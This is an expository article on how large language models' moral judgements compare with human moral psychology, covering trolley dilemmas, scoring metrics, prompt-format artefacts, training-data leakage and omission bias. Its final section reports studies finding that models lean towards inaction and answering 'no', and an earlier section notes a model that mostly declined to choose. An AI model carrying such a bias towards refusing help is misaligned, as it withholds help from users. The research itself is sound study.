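# Comparing AI Moral Judgements with Human Moral Psychology: Dilemma Tests, Trust Games and Brain Imaging

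## Human moral judgement, language models and what can be compared

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language, including moral ones. Researchers compare their answers with people's by giving them the dilemmas, questionnaires and economic games that psychologists devised for human subjects. Some also compare the activity inside a model with brain scans of people making moral judgements. Much of this work starts from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named.

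In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track beside a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him off. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others, and in both one person would die to save five.

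People's verdicts (their answers, apart from any reasons they offer) still differ sharply between the two cases. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of both to about 2,600 visitors to a Harvard website. Of those who read the switch case, 89% said turning the trolley was permissible, but only 11% of those who read the footbridge case said the same of shoving the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from some 70,000 people and also found more support for acting in the switch case, in every country. Their percentages were quite different, though. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to act in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case.

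The wording of the question probably does not explain the jump from 11% to 51%. Awad and colleagues asked what the man on the bridge should do, which is, if anything, a stricter test than asking whether he may do it. Differences between the samples are a more likely cause. Nearly two thirds of Hauser's respondents were forty or older, and approval of pushing in that study fell from 21% among teenagers to 6% among people in their fifties. Three quarters of those who filled in Awad's optional survey were under 32, and three quarters were men. But only 18% of Hauser's respondents in their twenties approved, so age cannot explain the whole increase. Anyone who reports that a model answers "as people do" therefore needs to specify which people were surveyed and when.

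### Two theories of moral judgement

Most trolley comparisons use dual-process theory, the view that moral judgement draws on a fast, emotional response and a slower, deliberate one, which can conflict. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, argues that automatic emotion drives characteristically deontological judgements, which treat certain acts as wrong even when they would bring about more good, while controlled thinking drives characteristically utilitarian judgements, which favour the outcome with the least harm overall. On this account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong negative reaction that usually overrides the calculation that five lives outweigh one. Throwing a switch sets off a weaker reaction, so the calculation usually prevails. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the two processes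 to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and its manual mode, which is flexible but slow. His evidence comes from brain imaging, patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion, and experiments that distract people while they judge.

Dual-process theory does not specify which feature of the footbridge case provokes the emotional reaction. The theory could be right whether the reaction comes from touching the victim, using him as a means, or something else.

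Proponents of Moral Foundations Theory hold that moral concern has several distinct bases, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and link each to a different problem in human evolution. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two clusters that the theory predicts, with care and fairness centred on individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding groups together. The main rival is the theory of dyadic morality, whose defenders argue that all these concerns reduce to perceived harm. Human data support neither theory cleanly, because researchers often find several dimensions that correlate with one another.

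The two theories are useful for comparing different aspects of moral judgement. A trolley case sets harm against harm, so nearly everything in it falls under the care foundation. A model could match people's judgements on every trolley case and still treat loyalty or sanctity quite differently from them. A questionnaire on the foundations provides little evidence of what a respondent does when two life-and-death considerations conflict.

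### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

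$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model answers "yes" to the switch case with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, so the model then answers "yes" about 84% of the time. At temperatures near zero, such as the 0.01 that Yu and colleagues used, it answers "yes" almost every time. A hundred runs of one model therefore differ from a survey of a hundred people. The 11% who approved of shoving the man were individuals who disagreed with the rest, whereas a model's minority answers all come from a single distribution, and the experimenter can practically eliminate them by lowering the temperature.

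Training on next-word prediction yields a base model, which continues documents. Given the footbridge case, a base model may continue with an answer, another exam question or a string of forum comments. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good replies and ratings or other reward signals. This stage can directly alter moral answers because the people who write the examples and set the rewards have views on how an assistant should respond to a question about killing someone. Many current assistants also generate long reasoning text before they answer, and every token of it changes the probabilities of the final verdict.

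Researchers often test more than the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and calls outside tools. The same model may give a different verdict in a different harness with different standing instructions.

Comparing models with people can still be meaningful, but a match between their answers could have more than one cause. The trolley problem is among the most discussed examples in modern ethics, and the text that models learn from presumably includes the cases, the usual answers and the percentages of people who give them. A model can give the usual answer to the footbridge case because it has learned a general pattern in how people judge harm, or because it has learned the answer to that particular case.

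### Five levels of comparison

*Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated overview from the research group MINT, attributes part of the disagreement in this field to tests that define moral competence differently, which leads researchers to different conclusions about what models can do. It helps to distinguish verdicts, how verdicts shift when one feature of a case changes, stated reasons, behaviour in games with payoffs, and internal activity.

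Verdicts are the easiest data to collect and the least informative. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) points out that the switch and footbridge cases differ in more than one way. The footbridge case involves physical contact, and it makes the victim's death a means of saving the five, whereas in the switch case the death is a side effect. Two respondents can therefore give the usual verdicts, accepting the switch and rejecting the push, for different reasons. One may object to using a person as a means and the other to pushing people. A third case, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge into the trolley's path, would separate them because only the first objection still applies.

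| Case | A: no using people as a means | B: no pushing people |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge, by pushing | not permissible | not permissible |
| Footbridge, by lever | not permissible | permissible |

Real people are a mixture of A and B. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had 332 people rate cases from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), using pairs that differed in a single feature. Participants rated dropping the man by lever 0.50 points lower than a matched case in which his fall was only a side effect, and 1.07 points higher than pushing him. They also rated actively dropping him 0.70 points lower than failing to prevent his fall. This is an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Of 18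 such pairs, 17 showed a statistically reliable difference in the expected direction.

The size of these shifts varies from story to story. In a set of cases labelled "burning", the means/side-effect distinction moved ratings by 1.12 points, while contact moved them by only 0.24 to 0.37. In the trolley set, contact had the larger effect. A model that reproduces the human shift in one story may therefore still weigh the features wrongly, and checking this requires several stories. Even so, a model is much less likely to match the shifts by recall than to match two famous verdicts that way, particularly if the experimenter has written new stories.

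Even people often give reasons that don't account for their moral verdicts. Hauser and colleagues asked respondents who had approved of turning the trolley but disapproved of shoving the man to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and gave it as the basis of the judgement. Of the 330 explanations they could code, 30% were sufficient. Other respondents wrote that it was a gut feeling, or defended one verdict by counting lives and the other by the wrongness of killing, without noticing that the two rules conflict. Cushman and colleagues found that the share of sufficient justifications varied with the principle that separated the cases. It was 81% for action versus omission, 60% for contact versus no contact, and 32% for harm as a means versus harm as a side effect.

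A language model can match the human verdicts here but differ from people by giving much better reasons for them. The doctrine of double effect holds that it may be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Philosophers have written about the doctrine at length, and a model trained on their work can presumably recite it on request, which most of Hauser's respondents could not do. But the doctrine may not have influenced the model's verdict, and the human results are a reason not to assume that it did.

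Hauser and colleagues also warn that they studied judgement, not behaviour. One small staged experiment suggests how far the two can diverge. In 2017 Michael Stevens, who presents the YouTube channel Vsauce, put seven people one at a time in what they took to be a working train-switching station, with five workers on one track and one on the other. Five of the seven did not pull the lever. Games with payoffs let researchers study conduct without staging a disaster. In a trust game, one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies, and the other player decides how much to return. Awad and colleagues cite research, so far only from Western societies, in which people regarded those who endorse the sacrifice in trolley dilemmas as less trustworthy and were less likely to choose them as partners. But a respondent who refuses to push the man in a trolley dilemma may still keep all the money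 in a trust game.

The remaining level is internal activity, which in people is usually measured with a brain scanner and in models consists of the numbers that pass between layers of the network as it processes text. Yu and colleagues studied this in seven open base models and their post-trained counterparts, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families (7 to 70 billion parameters). They fed in short scenarios sorted by moral foundation, averaged the internal activity for one foundation and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction in the model's activity that represents, say, loyalty. These directions also separated Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation. They were present in the base models, and post-training altered some of them. Adding a direction to a model's activity during a run shifted its moral answers predictably,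 which is better evidence that the direction matters than a correlation would be.

The separability of the directions is evidence about the structure of moral language as these models encode it. Yu and colleagues go too far in taking it as support for Moral Foundations Theory against the harm-based account. They built the directions from scenarios already sorted into the theory's categories, so the division was present from the start. The Reddit posts are only a partial check because their labels come from the same theory. People may also write about betrayal and cruelty in different words while judging both by the harm they perceive.

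### Prediction, process and merit

Suppose a study reports that a model agrees with the majority of people on 90% of a set of dilemmas. This figure supports the claim that the model predicts human judgements, for those dilemmas and those people. Readers may also take it to mean that the model reaches its judgements by a process similar to people's, or that its judgements are good, but it does not establish either. A printed table of the survey results would score higher without making any moral judgements.

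Claims about process need other evidence, and the history of dual-process theory shows how easily such evidence can fail. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of "personal" harms, such as pushing someone, than to disapprove of them, and they interpreted the delay as a sign of controlled thinking. McGuire and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which the harm had no compelling rationale, so nearly everyone rejected it quickly. Without those dilemmas the effect disappeared. Greene accepted the correction in 2009 and relied instead on newer studies, including an experiment in which a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgements but not deontological ones. He also conceded that a single system could in principle produce the judgements he attributes to two, by weighing features of the act alongside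 a utilitarian principle. A single network that had learned suitable weights would then give the same verdicts as people, and shift them as people do, without containing anything that corresponds to a conflict between emotion and deliberation.

Awad and colleagues draw a similar inference about people. The order of the cases was the same in all 42 countries, and they think basic cognitive processes explain this better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they give no evidence for this step. The objection seems right, and it also applies to language models, because a model that had learned the order from text would show the same regularity.

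*Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) separates the descriptive problem of why people approve of some sacrifices and reject others from the normative problem of when they ought to. Philosophers working on the normative problem have generally assumed that our natural responses are mostly correct. If they are, a model that shares them has some merit, although it may not give the right answers for the right reasons. Greene doubts this assumption. He and his colleagues compared reactions to pushing a man off a footbridge by hand, pushing him with a pole and dropping him through a trap door. They found that "personal force", the direct use of one's own muscles against the victim, strongly increased disapproval when the harm was also a means. Yet if a friend rang from the tracks for advice, hardly anyone would reply that it depends on whether he would have to push. If Greene is right that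 personal force does not matter morally, a model that treats the push and the trap door alike predicts people's judgements less well but is a better judge on this point. Someone who thinks that the aversion to pushing tracks a real wrong would consider the same model a worse judge.

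## How moral questions are put to a model and its answers scored

To get a model's verdict on a push or a trap door, a researcher writes a prompt and the model replies in text. Small decisions about the prompt, and about how to count the replies, can change the result. Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) is a useful example because a later team re-ran it and found that some of its findings came from the set-up. Takemoto adapted the Moral Machine, an online survey in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and respondents choose who dies, and gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMa 2, all models from 2023 or earlier.

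### From a case to a data point

The researcher first chooses the vignettes, the short written cases that respondents judge. Published vignettes come with human answers, so the researcher does not need to run a survey, but a model may have seen the vignettes in training. Takemoto instead used a program that builds cases by combining attributes such as age, gender and the number of people at risk.

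A model could reasonably give different answers to "Is this wrong?", "What would you do?" and "How would most people rate this?", because the first asks for a judgement, the second for a choice and the third for a prediction. Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", which is not quite any of these. Wording strongly affected early chatbots' answers. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that the 2023 version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five when only the phrasing of the question changed.

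The answer format limits how much of its view a model can express. Takemoto required models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", which makes scoring easy but rules out "it depends". Free text allows such answers, but a short essay may leave out points the model could have made. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. The open-ended answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72% against those checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write a checklist instead, the models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. Some low scores therefore come from how researchers ask. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the checklist task may mostly reward listing many considerations.

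The researcher then runs the prompt repeatedly and counts the answers. If a model outputs "acceptable" with probability $p$, the observed share of "acceptable" answers in $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 runs and about 16 for 10 runs.

Where a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can skip the sampling and read $p$ directly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did this for cases with two options, one of which follows a moral rule while the other breaks it. They added up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each letter, such as "A" and "a", and computed

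$$\frac{p(\text{follows})}{p(\text{follows}) + p(\text{breaks})}$$

This formula ignores the probability of any output other than the two letters, so a model that puts 3% on the rule-following letter, 1% on the other and 96% on the start of a refusal scores 0.75.

Refusals also complicate the scoring of sampled answers. Takemoto discarded any reply that did not clearly pick a case. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated his test on LLaMa2-7B-chat and could use about 80% of its replies. The larger LLaMa2-13b-chat mostly replied that it could not choose, so they left it out of the analysis, although they think declining was the better response. Discarding refusals can also inflate a model's measured agreement with people. If a model refuses 60 of 100 dilemmas and sides with the human majority on 36 of the other 40, its agreement is 90%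 when refusals are excluded and 36% when they are included. Some researchers try to prevent refusals, and Oh and Demberg tested an instruction never to begin a reply with "I". Such an instruction can change the verdicts as well as the refusals, so it is safer to report the refusal rate next to the score.

One-word answers are easy to turn into data, since a program can search each reply for the permitted labels. Longer replies need a human reader or another model to classify them, and any classification mistakes enter the results. Last, the researcher compares the model's answers with those of people, who should have seen the same wording and options. Survey designers usually vary the order of options from one respondent to the next, so always showing the model one order makes its survey different from theirs.

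### Four ways to score the same answers

Let $h_i$ be the share of people who call the act in dilemma $i$ acceptable, and $m_i$ the share of a model's runs that do. Majority agreement is the fraction of dilemmas on which $h_i$ and $m_i$ fall on the same side of one half. The correlation, $r$, measures how well the model's values rise and fall with the human ones along a straight line; studies that use rating scales correlate mean ratings in the same way. For $N$ dilemmas, the mean absolute gap is

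$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i - m_i|$$

Distributional agreement is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of human answers. One simple measure is the overlap between the two distributions, $1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |h_{ik} - m_{ik}|$, where $h_{ik}$ and $m_{ik}$ are the shares of human and model answers to question $i$ that choose option $k$. The overlap runs from 0 to 1.

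Suppose 90%, 60%, 55% and 40% of people call the acts in four dilemmas acceptable. Model A gives the same answer each time it is run on the same dilemma, while model B's answers vary.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Dilemma 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Dilemma 3 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Dilemma 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Majority agreement | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
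| Correlation | | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute gap | | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Mean overlap | | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Model A sides with the majority every time, but its gaps are 0.10, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.40, an average of about 0.34. It treats a 55–45 split as if everyone agreed. Model B picks the minority answer on that question and so loses a point on majority agreement, but it describes the population much better. Model A is the better choice for finding the most common answer, and Model B for finding how divided people are. The second aim matters most on contested questions, which is why Russo and colleagues (2026) examine human disagreement as well as the majority view.

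With two options, the overlap is one minus the gap. On a rating scale, the gap can be zero even when there is no overlap. For example, if half of a sample rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the human mean but none of the human answers.

Lowering the temperature doesn't change a model's majority answer, but it can considerably widen or narrow the gap between the model's answers and people's, so a reported gap describes the model at a particular temperature.

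A model's choices can also favour the same options as people's, but too strongly. Moral Machine studies measure the strength of a preference by the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024 favoured humans over animals with an AMCE above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people.

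### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

The best-known early result comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings from earlier psychological studies. The correlation was 0.95 and held across ages and genders, according to Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models might stand in for human participants in some studies, but noted that models average over individual differences and handle culture poorly.

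A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach when the scenarios vary widely, as these 464 did. They included both moral and immoral acts, and the immoral ones ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. In a hypothetical set, half the acts are good, with human ratings that average 3, and half are bad, with ratings that average −3, and the standard deviation within each half is 1. A model that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with human ratings at 0.95, even though it could not distinguish rudeness from assault. Nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 was this crude, but the correlation alone does not rule it out.

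Correlation also stays the same if all of a model's ratings are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. If people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the ratings differ by an average of 1.5 points.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by comparing ratings from text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, and GPT-4o, from 2024, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), correlations were again high, but the model's rating differed clearly and meaningfully from the human one in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. Across all 60 situations,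 one model used nine distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

The contrast between nine values and 57 somewhat overstates the problem. An average over hundreds of people can be a fraction, while a single respondent using whole numbers never gives one, so some clumping is expected from any one rater. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, so a psychologist who used those scores to choose two equally bad acts for an experiment could easily pick a badly matched pair.

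### How labels and order produced apparent preferences

The gaps in Grizzard's study concern the content of the situations, but Oh and Demberg found that the layout of a question can produce a model's apparent moral preferences.

They first repeated Takemoto's test on LLaMa2-7B-chat with his settings and 50,000 cases, and got nearly the same results. The model seemed to favour larger groups over smaller ones, the old over the young, and men over women. Then they changed the format. In one version they swapped the labels, so that the first case on the page was "Case 2". In another they swapped the cases and left the labels alone. In a third they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the letter labels, the model almost always either gave no valid answer or chose (B), and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

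This was puzzling, because a model that always picks (B) should show no preferences in a well-designed experiment. Oh and Demberg traced the effect to the program that generated the cases. The option that favoured the larger group appeared as Case 1 in 6,256 cases and as Case 2 in only 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore favour the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25% of the time, which the analysis would report as a 50-point preference for saving more lives. The analysis would also show a preference for sparing pets and old people, because they too appeared mostly under Case 1.

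Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, showed almost no preference on many attributes, and one of them chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct had more consistent preferences, although many of these preferences differed from those Takemoto had reported.

They then compared 16 formats on four open models. These combined the two sets of labels with changes such as a different separator, a question mark at the end of the instruction, or "better for you" in place of "better for autonomous driving". The table gives the average share of answers that differed from those to the original prompt, and the share of cases in which all 16 answers matched.

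| Model | Changed, "Case 1/2" | Changed, "(A)/(B)" | Same in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Some of this instability is probably random. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and gave no baseline for how often answers change when the original prompt is run twice. A model that picks one case with probability 0.7 will give different answers to the same prompt in 42% of pairs of runs. But chance cannot explain the larger effects. Mistral-7B-Instruct changed its answer in 78% of cases when the two cases were swapped, so its answers mostly followed the label.

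Oh and Demberg also checked whether the models could do the task, using cases in which one option killed people and the other spared them. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct chose to spare them 99% of the time when the options were labelled with numbers and 94% when they were labelled with letters. LLaMa2-7B-chat did so 90% of the time with numbers and 51% with letters, the latter about the rate expected from guessing. Oh and Demberg conclude that the small model partly failed to follow instructions, while the large one understood the task but failed at moral reasoning.

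Oh and Demberg's conclusion about the large model goes further than their evidence. When the two options differed in only one attribute, they counted a case as unstable unless the model gave the same answer to three versions of the prompt. Choosing at random between two options would fail this test 75% of the time. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct failed it about 70% of the time for gender, but only 16% for humans against pets and 22% for larger against smaller groups. This suggests that the model has consistent preferences on the last two questions and almost none on whether to spare a man or a woman, which many people would consider reasonable. Oh and Demberg did show that, at least in these models, a single prompt format cannot distinguish a real preference from a habit of choosing the first label. They did not test GPT-4 with the 16 formats.

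They advise balancing every attribute across positions and labels, testing several prompts with the same meaning, and reporting how much the answers vary. People seem to need these precautions less, though survey designers take them anyway. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a yes–no bias when dilemmas were reworded in logically equivalent ways, while human responses stayed relatively stable.

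### Irrelevant emotional context

Shaw and colleagues kept the moral question the same and put an unrelated text or image before it. They drew on experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. They chose 30 short texts and 30 images from existing psychological collections, a third of each positive, a third neutral and a third negative. A positive text might describe a picnic and a negative one a foul smell. They removed anything that might excuse a person from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family, and separated each text from the moral question with the word "Later".

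Shaw and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1, released in 2024 and 2025. Each question in one set offered two actions. In the easy half of the set, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The researchers ran each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Negative texts lowered the probability of the rule-following action in every model. Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest drop, an average of more than 30 percentage points on the easy questions.

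Around two thirds of that drop came from putting any story at all before the question, whatever its emotional tone. Every kind of text lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score, even positive and neutral text, and no model's score fell much more than 10 points further with negative texts than with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the largest model, changed least. Its shifts were not statistically significant on the harder two-option questions, or when it judged other people's conduct in everyday situations and in posts from a Reddit forum. Images shifted scores by less than two points on average, even in the model they affected most.

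Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and in two models it increased it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B considered how an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and what the user would then be likely to do. This suggests that the model was partly predicting behaviour instead of judging what was right. The texts addressed the reader as "you", which may have encouraged the model to treat the whole prompt as a story to continue. If so, it misunderstood the question, which is different from the mood effects psychologists describe in people, even if both shift answers in the same direction. Shaw and colleagues compared their results with older human experiments and did not give people the same texts, so they can show only a loose similarity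 between models and people.

Errors are harder to define when the added emotion concerns the people in the dilemma. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) presents a test that adds vivid descriptions, such as "terrified screams", of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve, but keeps the physical consequences the same. A strict utilitarian would say the descriptions change nothing. Someone else might reply that they convey how bad the suffering is, which the bare version left vague.

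### Published cases in the training data

None of these precautions deals with leakage, the presence of test items in a model's training text. The human ratings in the 464-scenario study came from papers published before GPT-3.5's release, so the model may have recalled them, just as a model may recall the usual trolley verdicts. Schröder and colleagues suspect that familiar wording explains much of the 0.95 correlation. They argue that language models generalise to text that looks similar, but not necessarily to cases with a similar meaning.

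To test this, they changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios with small edits, sometimes by altering a single letter. They then collected new ratings from people and several models. Positive numbers in the table mean the act was rated morally good on average.

| Original and edited act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
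| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

The ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, barely changed after the first two edits. It may have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", but a misprint is not a plausible explanation for "mosquito". Its rating changed more than people's did on the third edit, so it did not ignore meaning altogether. Many of the edited acts are very odd, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. Even so, a model that had learned how people judge harm should have changed its rating when a mosquito replaced the neighbour. Schröder and colleagues found notable differences from people's ratings even in Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers had trained further on some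 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Different models also disagreed considerably with one another about the new items.

The surest remedy is to write new cases and keep them private until after the test. But new cases need new human answers, which removes much of the saving that made models attractive as substitutes for participants. Rewording existing cases takes less work. If the new wording keeps the meaning, the model's verdict should stay the same, and if a small edit changes the meaning, the verdict should change about as much as people's verdicts do. The two checks work best together, because a model that recognises a famous dilemma under any wording will pass the first check, and one that reacts to every change of wording may pass the second.

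Finally, interpreting a score requires a human reliability ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another. To estimate it for a correlation, researchers split the human sample at random and correlate the average ratings of the two halves. If that correlation is 0.90, a standard correction for half-sized samples, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of about 0.95 for the full sample. Even a model whose answers matched the true population averages would correlate with the sample at only about $\sqrt{0.95}$, or 0.97. The same reasoning applies to gaps. If the human shares in the four-dilemma example came from 50 people, a second survey of 50 would differ from the first by about 0.07 on average. Model B's gap of 0.06 is no larger than the expected difference between two such surveys, while model A's gap of 0.34 is nearly five times that difference.

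## Sacrificial dilemmas: harming one to save several

A close match between a model's judgements and people's holds only for the dilemmas tested, so it matters how those dilemmas differ. In sacrificial dilemmas, researchers most often vary whether the agent acts or stands by, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the victim would have been harmed anyway.

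### What the cases vary

In the switch case, saving the five requires pulling a lever. Someone who leaves it alone may object to killing, or may simply prefer not to intervene. A dilemma in which a moral rule, such as a duty to rescue a patient, calls for action can distinguish these motives, because only the person who follows moral rules will act.

A harm is a means when the plan depends on it. One test is to imagine the victim gone. Without the worker on the side track, diverting the trolley would still save the five, but without the man on the footbridge, nothing would stop it. In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body did not stop it. The worker's death is therefore a means, even though the bystander only throws a switch. In the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues, an average of 72% chose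 to act in the loop case, compared with 81% in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. Very roughly, using a victim as a means accounts for 9 points of the 30-point drop from switch to footbridge, and pushing him, along with whatever else differs, accounts for the other 21.

Early language models, like people, approved of a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal than when it required personal force. *A moral Turing test* found this pattern in answers to Greene's dilemmas from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Those dilemmas had been in print for years, so the match is weak evidence that the models did more than recall their training data.

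A harm is avoidable if the victim would have been safe had the agent done nothing. Throwing a passenger out of a sinking lifeboat is an unavoidable harm if he would have drowned anyway, because it shortens his life but does not change whether he survives.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, varied three of these features in new stories. They drew the causal structure of a dilemma as a graph and used a language model to turn it into prose. They produced 50 scenarios with eight versions each, covering every combination of harm as a means or a side effect, avoidable or unavoidable, and caused by action or omission. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 (both models from 2023) rated some of the 400 items. Both people and models rated harm as less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable.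 Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference to either group's ratings.

The stories were new, so recall of famous verdicts cannot explain the first two results. The third is odd, since Cushman and colleagues had found a clear difference in how people judge acts and omissions. The generated stories probably did not convey that contrast strongly enough, and Fränken and colleagues discuss the limits of their method and ways to strengthen its effects. The third result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lacked an omission bias.

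### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a large omission bias in models' responses to realistic dilemmas, some adapted from historical events. Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all released in 2023 or 2024, with 285 people from a representative US sample. They asked the models either to say what a person would do or to give advice. Thirteen of the 22 problems set the greater good against a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

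The models chose the altruistic option in collective action problems more often than people did. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. According to PsyPost, this held whether or not acting broke a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot fully explain it.

The second study, with 474 people, also tested the effect of wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this effect with a user who is on an important call when a roommate needs help. "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay?" pose the same choice, but a respondent who leans towards "no" will answer "no" to both. To separate this from omission bias, a researcher needs cases in which helping means acting and cases in which it means not acting, each with both wordings. The table gives invented results for one model.

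| Share choosing to help | "Yes" means helping | "No" means helping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping requires action | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Helping requires no action | 75% | 95% | 85% |

Averaging across each row cancels the effect of wording and leaves an omission bias of 35 points. Averaging down the columns gives 55% and 80%, a 25-point bias towards "no". A researcher would conclude that this model is rather unhelpful from the top-left cell alone, and that it nearly always helps from the bottom-right cell alone.

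Cheung and colleagues found both biases in most of the models. People showed a weaker omission bias, and their answers shifted little with the wording. The third study, with 491 people, repeated the test on everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". 404 Media reports that the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. On questions about helping others, the models showed a large omission bias and people showed almost none. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

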